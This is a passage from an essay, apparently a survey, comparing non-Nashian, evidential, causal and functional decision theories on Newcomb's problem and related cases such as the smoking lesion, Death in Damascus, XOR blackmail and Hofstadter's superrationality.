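The two expected values are equal when 2,000,000p = 1,001,000, or p = 0.5005. EDT recommends one box above that threshold, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than a coin toss. The blogger thiagovscoelho (2025), in *against newcomb*, quotes the same threshold from the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez. At 95% accuracy, the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives expected values of 950,000 for one box and 51,000 for both.

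EDT's recommendation depends on how much likelier the million is if the agent takes one box than if the agent takes both, which the predictor's overall accuracy alone does not determine. Taking one box gives up a guaranteed $1,000 for a better chance of $1,000,000, so EDT recommends it only if the difference in probability exceeds 0.001. If a predictor always expects people to take one box, and 90% of them do, it is right 90% of the time. But the million is there for everyone, so EDT recommends taking both boxes.

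The same algebra works for NNDT with counterfactual probabilities. It recommends one box when

P(one box > full) − P(both boxes > full) > 0.001.

So instead of p, NNDT needs the probability that the box would be full if the agent took one box and the probability that it would be full if she took both. Past games provide an estimate of p but not of these two probabilities.

One could assume that the prediction would have been right with probability p under either choice. NNDT then reproduces EDT's values, including the threshold of 0.5005. Alternatively, one could use the correct-prediction function from the four-world table, which always moves to a world with a correct prediction when the choice changes. Suppose, however, that the predictor tosses a fair coin and all four worlds have probability 0.25. The function then makes P(one box > full) equal to 0.75 and P(both boxes > full) equal to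 0.25, so one box is worth $750,000 and both are worth $251,000. CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes here, and they are surely right, because the coin would have landed the same way whatever the agent chose. Fourny doesn't use the function for a predictor like this. But NNDT is then left without a ready-made rule for fallible predictors, and someone has to judge how far each prediction would have changed with the choice.

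That judgement can be expressed as the probability d that the opaque box would be full if the agent took one box and empty if she took both. Let c be the probability that it would be full either way, and ignore the possibility that the prediction would have been wrong either way. Taking one box is then worth 1,000,000 × (c + d), and taking both is worth 1,000,000c + 1,000, so taking one box is better if d is above 0.001. An agent who thinks the one-boxer's counterfactuals have even a 1% chance of being true should therefore take one box, unless she thinks it a mistake to use such counterfactuals at all.

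*A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox* (Weber, 2016) also makes the answer depend on a threshold, but there the agent is uncertain about the order of moves. The agent takes one box if their confidence in the predictor, measured by the probability they assign to the order of moves, is high enough. Unlike d, the order of moves is an ordinary fact that a camera could record.

### A trait fixed in childhood

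Suppose that some people acquire a trait in early childhood that inclines them to take one box. The predictor checks each player's old medical file for the trait and puts the million in the box for anyone who has it. Of 1,000 players, half have the trait. 99% of those with the trait take one box, and 99% of those without it take both.

| | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Trait (box full) | 495 people get $1,000,000 | 5 people get $1,001,000 |
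| No trait (box empty) | 5 people get $0 | 495 people get $1,000 |
| Average | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The predictor is right 99% of the time. Under EDT, the expected value is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, the same as the averages in the table. EDT therefore recommends taking one box.

This assumes that the agent can't tell whether she has the trait. If she feels it as an urge to take one box, she already has the evidence that her choice would otherwise provide, and EDT recommends both boxes. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence. According to thiagovscoelho, Bermúdez uses it to argue that supposed real-life examples of Newcomb's problem are not Newcomb problems.

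NNDT's recommendation depends on whether the trait stays fixed when the agent supposes that she chooses differently. If it does, the opaque box is equally likely to be full whichever choice she makes. Taking one box then has an expected value of $500,000 and taking both $501,000, so NNDT recommends taking both, as CDT does. If the trait would have been different too, the probability that the opaque box is full is 0.99 if she takes one box and 0.01 if she takes both, so NNDT recommends taking one, as EDT does.

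Non-Nashian papers tend to let the past vary. *Nashian game theory is incompatible with quantum physics* (2021) uses the rule that a different choice would have had a different chain of past events leading to it. But this rule only requires some part of the past to differ. Ten of the thousand players acted out of character, so something besides the trait can affect a choice, perhaps a whim on the way to the table. In the closest world where a one-boxer takes both boxes, the player may have had a different whim but the same childhood, in which case the box is still full.

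Viger, Hoefer and Viger offer a reason to change more than the whim. They argue that a rational person's mental states fit together over time, and compare a decision to a golf swing, which needs its follow-through even after the ball has gone. On their account, this coherence links the choice to the prediction through a common cause. This plausibly justifies varying the agent's recent intentions, but it is harder to justify varying a trait she acquired at the age of five.

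Functional decision theory, a rival that also recommends taking one box in the standard problem, has a more definite rule. According to *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), an agent who imagines acting differently should imagine changes in everything that depends on the output of her decision-making procedure, and in nothing else. A predictor's simulation of her reasoning depends on that output, but an entry in an old medical file apparently doesn't, because nobody had to work through her reasoning to write it. Under this rule, she should apparently take both boxes in the childhood case and one box against a simulator.

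NNDT and EDT can therefore disagree even when they start from the same statistics. But when NNDT departs from EDT in this example, it does so by holding the trait fixed, as a causal decision theorist would, and the NNDT literature has no rule for when to do that.

### Does the dependence run both ways?

Fourny's 2019 distinction between NNDT and EDT relies on counterfactual dependence sometimes running in only one direction. But in 2015, Fourny and colleagues had called counterfactual dependence "a symmetrical relation". In *On the Importance of Correlations in Rational Choice* (2017), Fourny used this symmetry to argue that past moves can depend on a present decision, because if the present is correlated with the past, then the past is correlated with the present.

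That argument fails once the dependence may run in only one direction. In the childhood example, a player with a different trait would probably have chosen differently, but it doesn't follow that she would have had a different trait if she had chosen differently. The 2019 theory has to assume the backward dependence that the earlier papers derived from symmetry.

Asymmetry doesn't distinguish the theories in the case Fourny calculates either. If every possible prediction is correct, only w11 and w22 remain. If the agent had taken both boxes, the predictor would have expected both, and if the predictor had expected both, the agent would have taken both. In *Contingent free choice*, Fourny grants that perfect prediction could be described as a perfect correlation across all possible worlds, but avoids this description because it might cause confusion.

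The founding paper also mistakenly describes conditional probabilities as "always symmetric". Suppose only 100 of the 1,000 players had the trait, and 99% of each group again acted in character. Then 108 people would take one box, and 99 of them would find it full. The probability of a full box given that someone takes one box would be about 0.92, but the probability of taking one box given that it is full would be 0.99. Since EDT's probabilities can also be asymmetric, the closest-world function is a better basis for distinguishing NNDT from EDT, but NNDT can't be used to choose an action until someone has specified that function.

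### Wolpert and Benford's two games

William Newcomb, who invented the problem, said he would take only the opaque box because there was no point in fighting "a God-like being". Gregory Benford, a physicist who worked with Newcomb, later wrote about the problem with Wolpert. *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010), the preprint of their 2013 paper, sets out the two incompatible models, or games, that lead to the two answers.

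Wolpert and Benford start from the probabilities of the four combinations of choice and prediction, which can be built up in two ways. A player they call Fearful combines the probability of each choice with the probability of each prediction given the choice. Fearful controls the probability of each choice, the predictor controls how well predictions match choices, and Fearful does best by taking one box. A player called Realist combines the probability of each prediction with the probability of each choice given the prediction. Realist believes that the predictor controls only the prediction, and that Realist can choose with the same probabilities whatever the prediction was. Realist does best by taking both boxes. Each maximises expected payoff in their own game, so Wolpert and Benford see no conflict between dominance and expected utility.

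Nobody can play both games at once. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time for each choice, and the agent decides by tossing a coin. She then takes one box in 90% of the cases where the predictor predicted one box, but in only 10% of those where it predicted both. Her choices therefore vary with the prediction, which Realist's game rules out. Wolpert and Benford prove that this happens at any accuracy above one half, unless the agent is certain to make one particular choice, and conclude that the predictor's perfection is "a red herring".

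Their mathematics does not include time, so it applies equally if the "prediction" comes after the choice. That version makes the two assumptions easy to tell apart, because Fearful thinks the predictor may have watched the choice, while Realist thinks the choice was completely hidden.

In 2015, Fourny and colleagues cited Wolpert and Benford's solution as a probabilistic illustration similar to their own. That made sense when they regarded counterfactual dependence as statistical. But Fearful's calculation uses the probability of a prediction given a choice, as EDT does, so it doesn't support the later claim that NNDT differs from EDT.

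The description of Realist is also unfair to two-boxers. A causal decision theorist can accept that choices and predictions are correlated while denying that a choice affects what is in the box. In the childhood example, the choice and the prediction both depend on the trait, and neither influences the other. Wolpert and Benford leave out this possibility because they consider only two variables. If the trait is included as a third variable, a two-boxer can fully accept the predictor's record and still say that taking both boxes adds $1,000.

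### "Why aren't you rich?"

One-boxers who ask this can cite the childhood example, where they average $990,000, against $11,000 for people who take both boxes. Fourny (2017) similarly observes that agents who regard the prediction as perfectly correlated with their decision get $1,000,000, while the others get $1,000. But these averages are EDT's expected values. If the argument works, it supports EDT directly, and it supports NNDT only with counterfactuals that lead to the same choice.

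A causal decision theorist reads the table by rows. Among people with a full box, those who took both got $1,001,000 and those who took one got $1,000,000. Among people with an empty box, those who took both got $1,000 and those who took one got nothing. One-boxers are richer on average because nearly all of them started with a full box. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* compares them to business-class passengers, who are richer than other passengers, though not because they fly business class. The same chapter imagines a friend who has seen inside the box and will signal which choice would pay more. The friend would signal to take both, whether the box was full or empty.

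With a perfect predictor, every player chooses as predicted, so no row contains both one-boxers and two-boxers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Howard Sobel's view that this changes nothing, because a one-boxer would still have done better by taking both boxes. NNDT denies that the one-boxer would have done better.

*Two-boxing is irrational* attacks the causal reply by asking what a two-boxer is trying to achieve. She can't say she is trying to get as much money as possible, since she expects people who take one box to get more. Her aim can only be to get more than she *would have got* by taking one box. The paper argues that such an aim justifies an action only if it leads to another aim that can be stated without a "would". For example, a businessman who wants to make more than his rival would have made, and believes that this is $1 million, can aim to make more than $1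 million. A two-boxer believes she would have got nothing by taking one box, so her corresponding aim is to get more than nothing. But she must accept that she will also get more than nothing if she takes one box, so this aim gives her no reason to take both.

A causal decision theorist can reject the principle, since she thinks the point of choosing is to do better than she would have done otherwise. The principle doesn't help NNDT much either, because if counterfactual aims always need the support of non-counterfactual ones, it is unclear why anyone should calculate with NNDT's counterfactuals instead of EDT's conditional probabilities.

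*Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) treats the dispute about riches as a disagreement over what to vary in an imaginary experiment. If the experimenter varies only the act and keeps the box's contents fixed, taking both boxes always earns $1,000 more. If the experimenter instead varies people's decision theory before an accurate predictor examines them, people whose theory recommends one box tend to get the million. Greene still doesn't think that one-boxers' riches vindicate EDT, because its followers tend to end up poor when the contents are visible.

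According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal decision theorists can agree that, before the prediction, it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, while insisting that taking both is rational once the money is in place. Cultivating that disposition helps only if the predictor examines something the agent can still change. For example, an adult who adopts NNDT at thirty can't change a prediction based on what a doctor wrote in her file when she was five.

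## Comparing verdicts on other Newcomb-like cases

Fourny's founding paper applies NNDT to Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. Philosophers have devised many similar cases to test CDT and EDT, some without a predictor. Deriving NNDT's verdict on these from Fourny's formula requires judging what else would have been different if the agent had chosen differently, and in several cases that judgement determines the verdict.

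### The smoking lesion

The smoking lesion problem, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms described in 1980, involves a common cause but no predictor. In an imaginary world, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and tends to give them cancer. Smoking itself is harmless, but smokers get cancer more often than non-smokers because more of them have the lesion. An agent is deciding whether to smoke without knowing whether she has the lesion. Suppose 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers get cancer, getting cancer is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and smoking gives her pleasure worth $1,000.

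EDT uses those two percentages:

Smoke: 1,000 − 0.8 × 1,000,000 = −799,000

Abstain: −0.2 × 1,000,000 = −200,000

It therefore recommends abstaining. CDT uses the overall probability that she gets cancer, q, because smoking doesn't change it:

Smoke: 1,000 − 1,000,000q

Abstain: −1,000,000q

Smoking comes out $1,000 ahead whatever q is. Few philosophers dispute CDT's advice here, since abstaining gives up a pleasure and prevents nothing.

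As with the childhood trait, NNDT's verdict depends on whether the lesion stays fixed when she supposes that she chooses differently. If it stays fixed, NNDT recommends smoking, as CDT does. If it changes with her choice, in line with the statistics, NNDT uses EDT's probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and recommends abstaining.

Fourny's definition of NNDT supports holding the lesion fixed, because it makes a *prediction* depend counterfactually on the choice, and a lesion isn't a prediction. But Fourny's *Contingent free choice* mentions common causes as a well-known source of counterfactual dependence without causation, and the lesion is a common cause of smoking and cancer. Taken literally, this remark implies that people should give up smoking to avoid a disease that smoking doesn't cause. Holding the lesion fixed gives more sensible advice, but a two-boxer will say that the money in the box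 should be held fixed too. Defenders of NNDT therefore need to explain why predictions should be treated differently from lesions.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Functional Decision Theory* that the two cases differ. Suppose that, before the predictor examines her, a follower of CDT is offered a binding commitment to take only one box. She would accept, because the commitment would cause the predictor to put the million in that box. If, before any cancer developed, she were offered a binding commitment never to smoke, she would refuse, because it would do nothing for her health. Two-boxers already accept that the first commitment would make them richer, but they still take both boxes if nobody offered it in time.

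*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander 2026) gives a mechanical rule for holding the lesion fixed. Four equations determine whether the agent has the lesion, whether she smokes, whether she gets cancer and how well off she is. To find what would have happened if she had smoked, one deletes the equation for smoking and sets smoking to "yes" in the others. Whether she has the lesion doesn't change, because smoking doesn't appear in the lesion's equation. NNDT can't use this rule everywhere, because in Newcomb's problem the rule would also hold the prediction fixed.

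Sjölander also complains that philosophers often claim one theory outperforms another without saying how they measure performance. He proposes measuring how well a population would do if someone, perhaps through education, got all its members to follow the theory. EDT would do badly by that measure, since nobody would smoke but just as many people would get cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the correlation EDT relies on would also disappear, because there would be no smokers left to compare with non-smokers. They call the smoking lesion problem "badly confused", partly because the agent has to be unsure about her own desires, and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

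### A prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy

Suppose the agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against someone who thinks almost exactly as she does. The two are in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

These are the payoffs from Newcomb's problem, as Lewis's 1979 paper explains. Defecting is equivalent to taking $1,000 and cooperating to leaving it, and each prisoner gets $1 million if and only if the other leaves the $1,000. The other prisoner's choice therefore plays the same role as the prediction in Newcomb's problem.

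Unlike the predictor in Newcomb's problem, the other prisoner isn't predicting anything. Lewis answered that Newcomb's problem only needs a process that reliably matches the agent's choice, so that someone could have used it to predict her. No one has to make the prediction, and the process doesn't have to finish before she chooses. One good way to predict what a person will do is to put a replica of her in the same situation and watch, and the other prisoner is such a replica even if no one is watching.

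If the replica matches the agent's choice with probability p, EDT's values are the same as for a fallible predictor, so EDT recommends cooperating when p is above 0.5005, which is only slightly better than chance. CDT recommends defecting because it pays $1,000 more whatever the other prisoner does.

NNDT's published verdict is to cooperate. Fourny assumes that if one player had picked a different strategy, the other would have picked that strategy too. The choice is therefore between both cooperating, which pays $1,000,000, and both defecting, which pays $1,000. With a less faithful copy, the same formula still favours cooperating if doing so would raise the probability that the other prisoner cooperates by more than 0.001.

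Lewis's argument shows that the payoffs match, but not that the other prisoner would have chosen differently if the agent had. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, compares the Prisoner's Dilemma to an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which nobody examines the agent and the opaque box contains the million if most other people take one box. If she considers herself typical, her choice is evidence of what the others do, but there is no specific link between her choice and theirs.

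Neal also questions whether cooperators do better than defectors. If partners meet at random within a single population, cooperators and defectors are equally likely to meet a cooperator, so cooperators end up $1,000 worse off on average. Cooperators can do better if some groups cooperate more than others and people meet partners from their own group. Suppose that 90% of people cooperate in one group and 10% in another of the same size. Cooperators then average $820,000 and defectors $181,000, because most cooperators belong to the cooperative group. But within each group, defectors still average $1,000 more than cooperators, and nobody can join the better group by cooperating. Neal concludes that players who care only about their own payoffs should defect, and attributes the feeling that they shouldn't to moral intuition.

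This is a good reply to anyone who recommends cooperating because cooperators tend to be richer. It has less force when two near-copies reason the same way, since they share the deliberation that produces the choice. But few real opponents are near-copies, and Neal's election example shows what can happen if one extends the argument to people who merely have something in common. A voter is liberal because she is tolerant, but she is also conscientious, a trait more common among conservatives. Her voting is evidence that other conscientious people will vote, and most of them support the other candidate, so EDT recommends that she stay at home. NNDT would agree if one assumed that the other conscientious voters would have acted differently if she had. There is little reason to assume that, but NNDT does not rule it out.

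### Death in Damascus

In Death in Damascus, a case that Gibbard and Harper discussed in 1978, CDT's advice depends on what the agent expects to do, unlike in the smoking lesion problem and the prisoner's dilemma. In the version in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017), Death tells the agent that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay in Damascus or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and she dies if she and Death are in the same city. Death chose his city yesterday by perfectly predicting where she would go, and he can't change it. She values her life at $1,000.

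| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stays in Damascus | 0 | 1,000 |
| Agent flees to Aleppo | 999 | −1 |

If she is 90% sure that she will stay, she is also 90% sure that Death is in Damascus. CDT then values staying at 100 and fleeing at 899. But as she comes to expect to flee, she becomes more confident that Death is in Aleppo, and staying looks better. CDT values the two options equally only when she is 50.05% sure that she will stay.

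Causal decision theorists disagree about what she should do at that point. James Joyce holds she may do anything, including tossing a coin, while Frank Arntzenius thinks CDT tells her only what to believe. Soares and Levinstein object that she dies either way and sometimes pays a dollar as well.

EDT recommends staying, because the agent expects 0 if she stays and −1 if she flees. NNDT also recommends staying. Under perfect prediction, Death would have been in Aleppo if she had gone there, so the only possible outcomes are dying in Damascus and dying in Aleppo, which differ only in the travel cost. Staying is still better when the prediction is imperfect. If Death has a 90% chance of finding her whichever city she chooses, staying is worth 100 and fleeing 99.

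In Ahmed's 2014 version of the story, travel is free, and for $1 the agent can buy a coin whose toss Death can't predict and use it to pick a city. This gives her an even chance of surviving, so it is worth 500 − 1 = 499. Whatever she believes about where Death will be, at least one city is at least 50% likely to be safe, so CDT values going there at 500 or more. CDT, at least in Joyce's and Arntzenius's versions, therefore recommends against buying the coin, although an agent who doesn't buy it is certain to die. EDT recommends buying it, as does NNDT, provided that Death predicts the purchase but not the toss. However, the ideal players in *Contingent free choice* know everything that happens in their world. If Death knew that much, buying the coin would lose the agent a dollar without improving her chance of surviving.

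Soares and Levinstein add a different third option, climbing Mount Olympus. Dying there is worth 500 overall, because the agent gets to talk to the gods, while surviving there is worth −1. In either city, dying is worth 0 and surviving is worth 1,000. Wherever Death is, both cities are better for her than Olympus, so every standard version of CDT rules out the climb. EDT and NNDT compare the three places on the assumption that she dies in each, and recommend climbing. Soares and Levinstein consider this a more general counterexample to CDT, since no rule for dealing with instability can avoid it. But a committed two-boxer already accepts that people who avoid dominated options may end up worse off, and will probably accept it in this case too.

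### The psychopath button

In 2007, the philosopher Andy Egan described a case in which EDT's verdict seems better than CDT's, even though it involves no predictor. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them and thinks he probably isn't one, but he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button. He would much rather live alongside psychopaths than die.

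Egan gave no numbers, so suppose that not pressing the button is worth 0, and that pressing it is worth 100 if Paul isn't a psychopath and −1,000 if he is. Before choosing, Paul puts the probability that he is a psychopath at 0.05, and at 0.95 given that he presses.

CDT: 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45

EDT: 0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 1,000 = −945

CDT recommends pressing the button and EDT recommends not pressing it. *Egan and Agents* reports that when the paper's author informally asks philosophers without a background in decision theory, most agree with EDT. Joyce's version of CDT gives nearly the same verdict. As Paul inclines towards pressing, he grows more confident that he is a psychopath. He stops preferring to press once that probability passes 1/11 (about 0.09), and he ends up fairly sure that he won't press.

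For NNDT, the value of pressing depends on r, the probability that Paul would be a psychopath if he pressed:

NNDT: 100 × (1 − r) − 1,000r = 100 − 1,100r

Pressing is better if r is below 1/11. The story doesn't specify r because it doesn't define "psychopath". If psychopathy is a brain condition that we hold fixed whether or not Paul presses, r is 0.05 and he should press. If being a psychopath means being disposed to do things like pressing this button, he would be one if he pressed, so r is 1 and he shouldn't. He also shouldn't press if the button instead kills everyone whom an accurate predictor expected to press it, because the case then includes a prediction, which NNDT treats as varying with his choice.

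*Egan and Agents* proposes a modified EDT instead. The agent takes a feature that her choice is evidence for but doesn't cause, such as a lesion, and checks whether EDT's recommendation still makes sense if that feature is already settled. If it doesn't, she gives the feature the same probability conditional on each of her options. She therefore smokes in the smoking lesion problem, while Paul still doesn't press the button. So an evidential theory can treat the two cases differently without using NNDT's counterfactuals.

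### Functional decision theory

NNDT would benefit from a rule for deciding which facts vary with a choice. In functional decision theory (FDT), exactly those facts that depend on the output of the agent's decision procedure vary. Two calculators on opposite sides of the world give the same answer to 6288 + 1048 because they compute the same function, not because either affects the other. Similarly, an accurate predictor has to reproduce the agent's reasoning in some form, so it reaches the same result.

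In the notation used for the other theories, the formula is:

value of option A = sum over S of P(S given do(F = A)) × payoff(A, S)

F is the output of the agent's decision procedure. Judea Pearl's "do" operation sets F to A, updates everything that depends on F and leaves everything else unchanged. CDT can use the same formula with the agent's physical act in place of F, so only the effects of the act change. EDT leaves out "do" and uses probabilities conditional on the act.

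Yudkowsky and Soares use the term "subjunctive dependence" for the relation between F and whatever varies with it. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the opaque box would be full with probability 0.99 if F were "one box" and 0.01 if F were "both boxes". FDT therefore gives the same values as EDT and recommends taking one box. FDT also recommends cooperating with a near-copy, staying in Damascus and climbing Olympus. NNDT makes the same recommendations in all these cases.

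NNDT and FDT differ over where the dependence comes from. NNDT only requires that the prediction would have been correct whatever the agent chose. Its supporters have variously compared this to shared logic, entangled particles and a simulation that the agent can't distinguish from herself. FDT requires a shared computation, so it holds the smoking lesion fixed, since a lesion doesn't compute anyone's decision. In Yudkowsky and Soares's model, the lesion determines whether the agent likes smoking and therefore which of two decision procedures she is running. The procedure for people who like smoking controls her act only if she has the lesion, so smoking is worth $1,000 × p more than abstaining, where p is the probability that she has it.

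But the modeller still has to decide what the shared computation covers. Soares and Levinstein say the psychopath button can be modelled in several ways. They prefer to define psychopathy by how a person would act in various circumstances, which depends on the person's decision procedure, so FDT recommends leaving the button alone. In Joyce's similar "murder lesion" case, they instead treat the lesion as something that does not depend on the decision procedure. In that case, an agent is deciding whether to shoot a despot. A fifth of the population have a lesion that makes them more likely to shoot but also makes them miss. Shooting is worth 10 without the lesion and −30 with it, and not shooting is worth 0. Eight in ten people with the lesion shoot, compared with one in ten without it, so two-thirds of those who shoot have the lesion.

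EDT assigns shooting an expected value of about −16.7 and recommends against it. NNDT recommends shooting if the lesion stays fixed, since shooting is then worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, and recommends not shooting if the lesion varies in line with the statistics. FDT recommends shooting in the version that Soares and Levinstein work out, where the lesion sometimes overrides the agent's decision procedure but doesn't change what that procedure recommends. They acknowledge that filling in the details differently could change the answer. FDT therefore gives more guidance than NNDT but isn't a complete method.

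FDT and EDT give different verdicts on "XOR blackmail", which Soares and Benja Fallenstein published in 2015, even though the case involves an accurate predictor. A homeowner hears a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. She then gets a letter demanding $1,000. The sender knows whether she has termites, has predicted whether she would pay, and sent the letter only because she either has no termites and will pay or has termites and won't. EDT recommends paying, because a person who gets the letter and pays has no termites. CDT and FDT recommend refusing, because paying doesn't get rid of termites.

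NNDT could recommend either paying or refusing. With a perfect predictor, everyone who gets the letter either has termites and refuses or has none and pays. If the homeowner takes the letter's arrival as fixed, she would have had no termites if she had paid, so paying is worth −$1,000 and refusing −$1,000,000. If she instead holds the termites fixed and chooses a general policy for answering such letters, refusing is better. When she has no termites, a policy of paying costs her $1,000, while a policy of refusing means that no letter comes. When she has termites, she loses $1,000,000 under both policies. Perfect prediction holds under both approaches, so it doesn't determine which she should use, and the wrong one would let a blackmailer exploit her.

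### Objections to functional decision theory

FDT's most serious technical problem is that it requires agents to reason about what would follow from something impossible. If a procedure outputs "one box" for a given input, there is no possible world in which it outputs anything else for that input, just as there is none in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory theory of such reasoning. They reply that mathematicians reason well enough about what would follow from conjectures that may turn out to be false, and that an agent only needs to answer narrower questions about her own predictors.

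*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes FDT as a version of CDT that chooses a decision rule instead of an act and uses logical instead of physical causes. It also concludes that FDT needs something like a formal theory of logical causality. Soares and Levinstein add that FDT needs a measure of how similar two procedures have to be, which matters for inexact copies. NNDT avoids the problem of impossible outputs by assuming that each choice occurs in some possible world, but it has no measure of similarity either.

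Two-boxers object that FDT recommends dominated options. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that every theory has its own version of dominance, depending on what one holds fixed. Taking both boxes is dominant if one varies the act while holding the prediction fixed, but not if one varies the output of the procedure that the predictor is modelling. Defenders of NNDT can give the same reply. So dominance isn't a neutral argument for CDT, but this reply doesn't establish what one ought to hold fixed.

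Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* illustrates the causal side of this disagreement without appealing to dominance. An agent can take the left or right box. Someone predicted her choice and put $100 in each box if she was going to take the left one, or $10 in each if she was going to take the right one. The boxes always contain the same amount, so CDT is indifferent between them. EDT and NNDT value the left box at $100 and the right at $10, so they would have her pay up to $90 to take the left. FDT would presumably agree if the predictor had modelled her reasoning. A friend who could see inside the boxes would think she was wasting her money. Gallow says an agent who pays is confusing control over what she believes about the boxes with control over what is in them.

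A defender of NNDT can reply that the friend would have seen different amounts if the agent had been going to choose differently. That reply is consistent but assumes the counterfactual that Gallow rejects. The case shows the drawback of NNDT unusually clearly, since the agent pays $90 to choose between two boxes with identical contents.

Neal questions whether anyone needs a theory like FDT. In his realistic version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor collects data on how people in different categories choose and uses it to predict new participants' choices. These predictions can be accurate enough for EDT to recommend taking one box, but Neal argues that taking both is rational. FDT would apparently also recommend taking both, as it did in the case of the childhood medical file, and so would NNDT if the agent's category would have been the same whatever she chose.

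Neal then argues that nearly perfect prediction requires simulating a person's thoughts in detail. If such a simulation is conscious, as functionalists would expect, the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation. As in Fourny's suggestion, her choice might then cause the prediction, so CDT also recommends taking one box. If both halves of the argument are right, FDT and CDT give the same advice in Newcomb's problem for every predictor that could exist.

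The argument's weak point is the claim that only a conscious simulation could predict so well. Yudkowsky and Soares allow the predictor's model to be a set of notes on scratch paper, and working through someone's reasoning on paper needn't create anyone who could wonder whether she is the simulation. FDT and CDT would give different verdicts for such a predictor, and NNDT would give the same verdict as FDT if the notes would have been correct whatever the agent chose.

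The table compares the recommendations. An NNDT verdict is marked "published" if Fourny gives it himself and "derived" if it follows from applying his formula to the case.

| Case | CDT | EDT | FDT | NNDT | Basis of NNDT verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, accurate modeller | Both boxes | One box | One box | One box | Published for a perfect predictor |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Abstain | Smoke | Smoke if the lesion is fixed, abstain if it varies | Derived |
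| Prisoner's dilemma with a near-copy | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Published for players who would choose alike |
| Death in Damascus, $1 travel cost | Unstable | Stay | Stay | Stay | Derived |
| Death in Damascus with a coin for sale | Don't buy (Joyce, Arntzenius) | Buy | Buy | Buy, unless Death foresees the coin | Derived |
| Death on Olympus | Either city | Climb | Climb | Climb | Derived |
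| Psychopath button | Press at first, then unstable | Don't press | Don't press, if psychopathy depends on the decision procedure | Press only if r is below 1/11 | Derived, with illustrative payoffs |
| Murder lesion | Shoot at first, then unstable | Don't shoot | Shoot, in Soares and Levinstein's version | Shoot if the lesion is fixed, don't if it varies | Derived |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Pay if the letter is fixed, refuse if choosing a policy with the termites fixed | Derived |
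| Two boxes with equal contents | Indifferent | Left | Left, if the predictor models the agent | Left | Derived |

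## Solving a game with simultaneous moves

An agent facing a predictor only has to ask how the prediction would have varied with her choice. In a game with simultaneous moves, the other player is also making a choice and asking the same question about her. The reasoning becomes circular because what each player should do depends on what the other would have done. Hofstadter resolved this circularity for symmetric games, and the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium (PTE) extends his solution to many asymmetric games.

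### Superrationality

In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) reprinted the column in which he put the prisoner's dilemma to twenty friends. Each friend made a single choice, which counted against all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators would get $3 each, two defectors would get $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator would get $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Each friend would therefore get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

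Hofstadter hoped his friends would realise that they would all reach the same answer, which left $57 and $19 as the only possible payoffs. Fourteen of the twenty defected and got $43 each, while the six cooperators got $15 each. One defector, Scott Buresh, came close to Hofstadter's reasoning. He assumed that everyone thought as he did, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, and correctly predicted six or seven cooperators. But he then treated that number as fixed, and defecting always pays more when the others' choices are fixed.

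Hofstadter compares the players to two schoolchildren in different states who each divide 507 by 13. Both will write 39, though neither influences the other. A child who first writes 49 and then corrects it changes her mind about what the other child wrote, without imagining that the other child's answer has changed. For the same reason, Hofstadter says a player should cooperate even if the others' answers are already on the table in sealed envelopes.

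The comparison explains how choices can match without influencing each other, but not why the matching answer should be "cooperate". Hofstadter's players choose by comparing what would happen if everyone gave each answer, which is not how children work out 507 ÷ 13. A causal decision theorist can agree that the same answer is rational for everybody and still hold that the answer is "defect".

In a symmetric game, the outcomes in which all players make the same choice lie on the diagonal of the table, and each of these outcomes gives all players the same payoff. Superrational players pick the best outcome on the diagonal. Hofstadter applied this to variants of the prisoner's dilemma, and Fourny stated it as a rule for all symmetric games.

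Superrationality requires great confidence in the other players. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf invented a game in which twenty people each have a button. Anyone who presses it gets $100. Anyone who refrains gets $1,000 if all twenty refrain, and nothing otherwise. Superrational players refrain, but Wolf said he would press. If the others decide independently, refraining has the higher expected payoff only when each of them is at least about 89% likely to refrain. At 89%, the chance that all nineteen others refrain is about 0.1, so refraining is worth about $100 on average, the same as pressing. Hofstadter worried that intelligent players would notice their own slight doubts, infer that everyone else had them too, and press.

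### The fallacy of the twins

Ken Binmore (2007), in *Game Theory: A Very Short Introduction*, calls this argument for cooperation the "fallacy of the twins". He grants that it would work if the players, Alice and Bob, were identical twins and the question were which inherited behaviour best promotes their fitness, but that would be a one-player game. In the prisoner's dilemma two people choose independently, so it is a mistake to assume that Bob will do whatever Alice does. Binmore adds that if their choices are correlated at all, they aren't playing the prisoner's dilemma.

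He finds the same mistake in the claim that every vote counts because thousands of like-minded people will vote if you do. Those people exist, he says, but your staying at home won't make them do the same.

Fourny doesn't discuss Binmore, but his theory suggests a reply. The table of a game doesn't specify what Bob would have done if Alice had chosen differently, so independence in Binmore's sense is a further assumption, which NNDT replaces with another. Binmore can reserve the name "prisoner's dilemma" for games in which independence holds, but that definition is very demanding. It excludes games between two people who are more likely to choose alike because they attended the same economics course.

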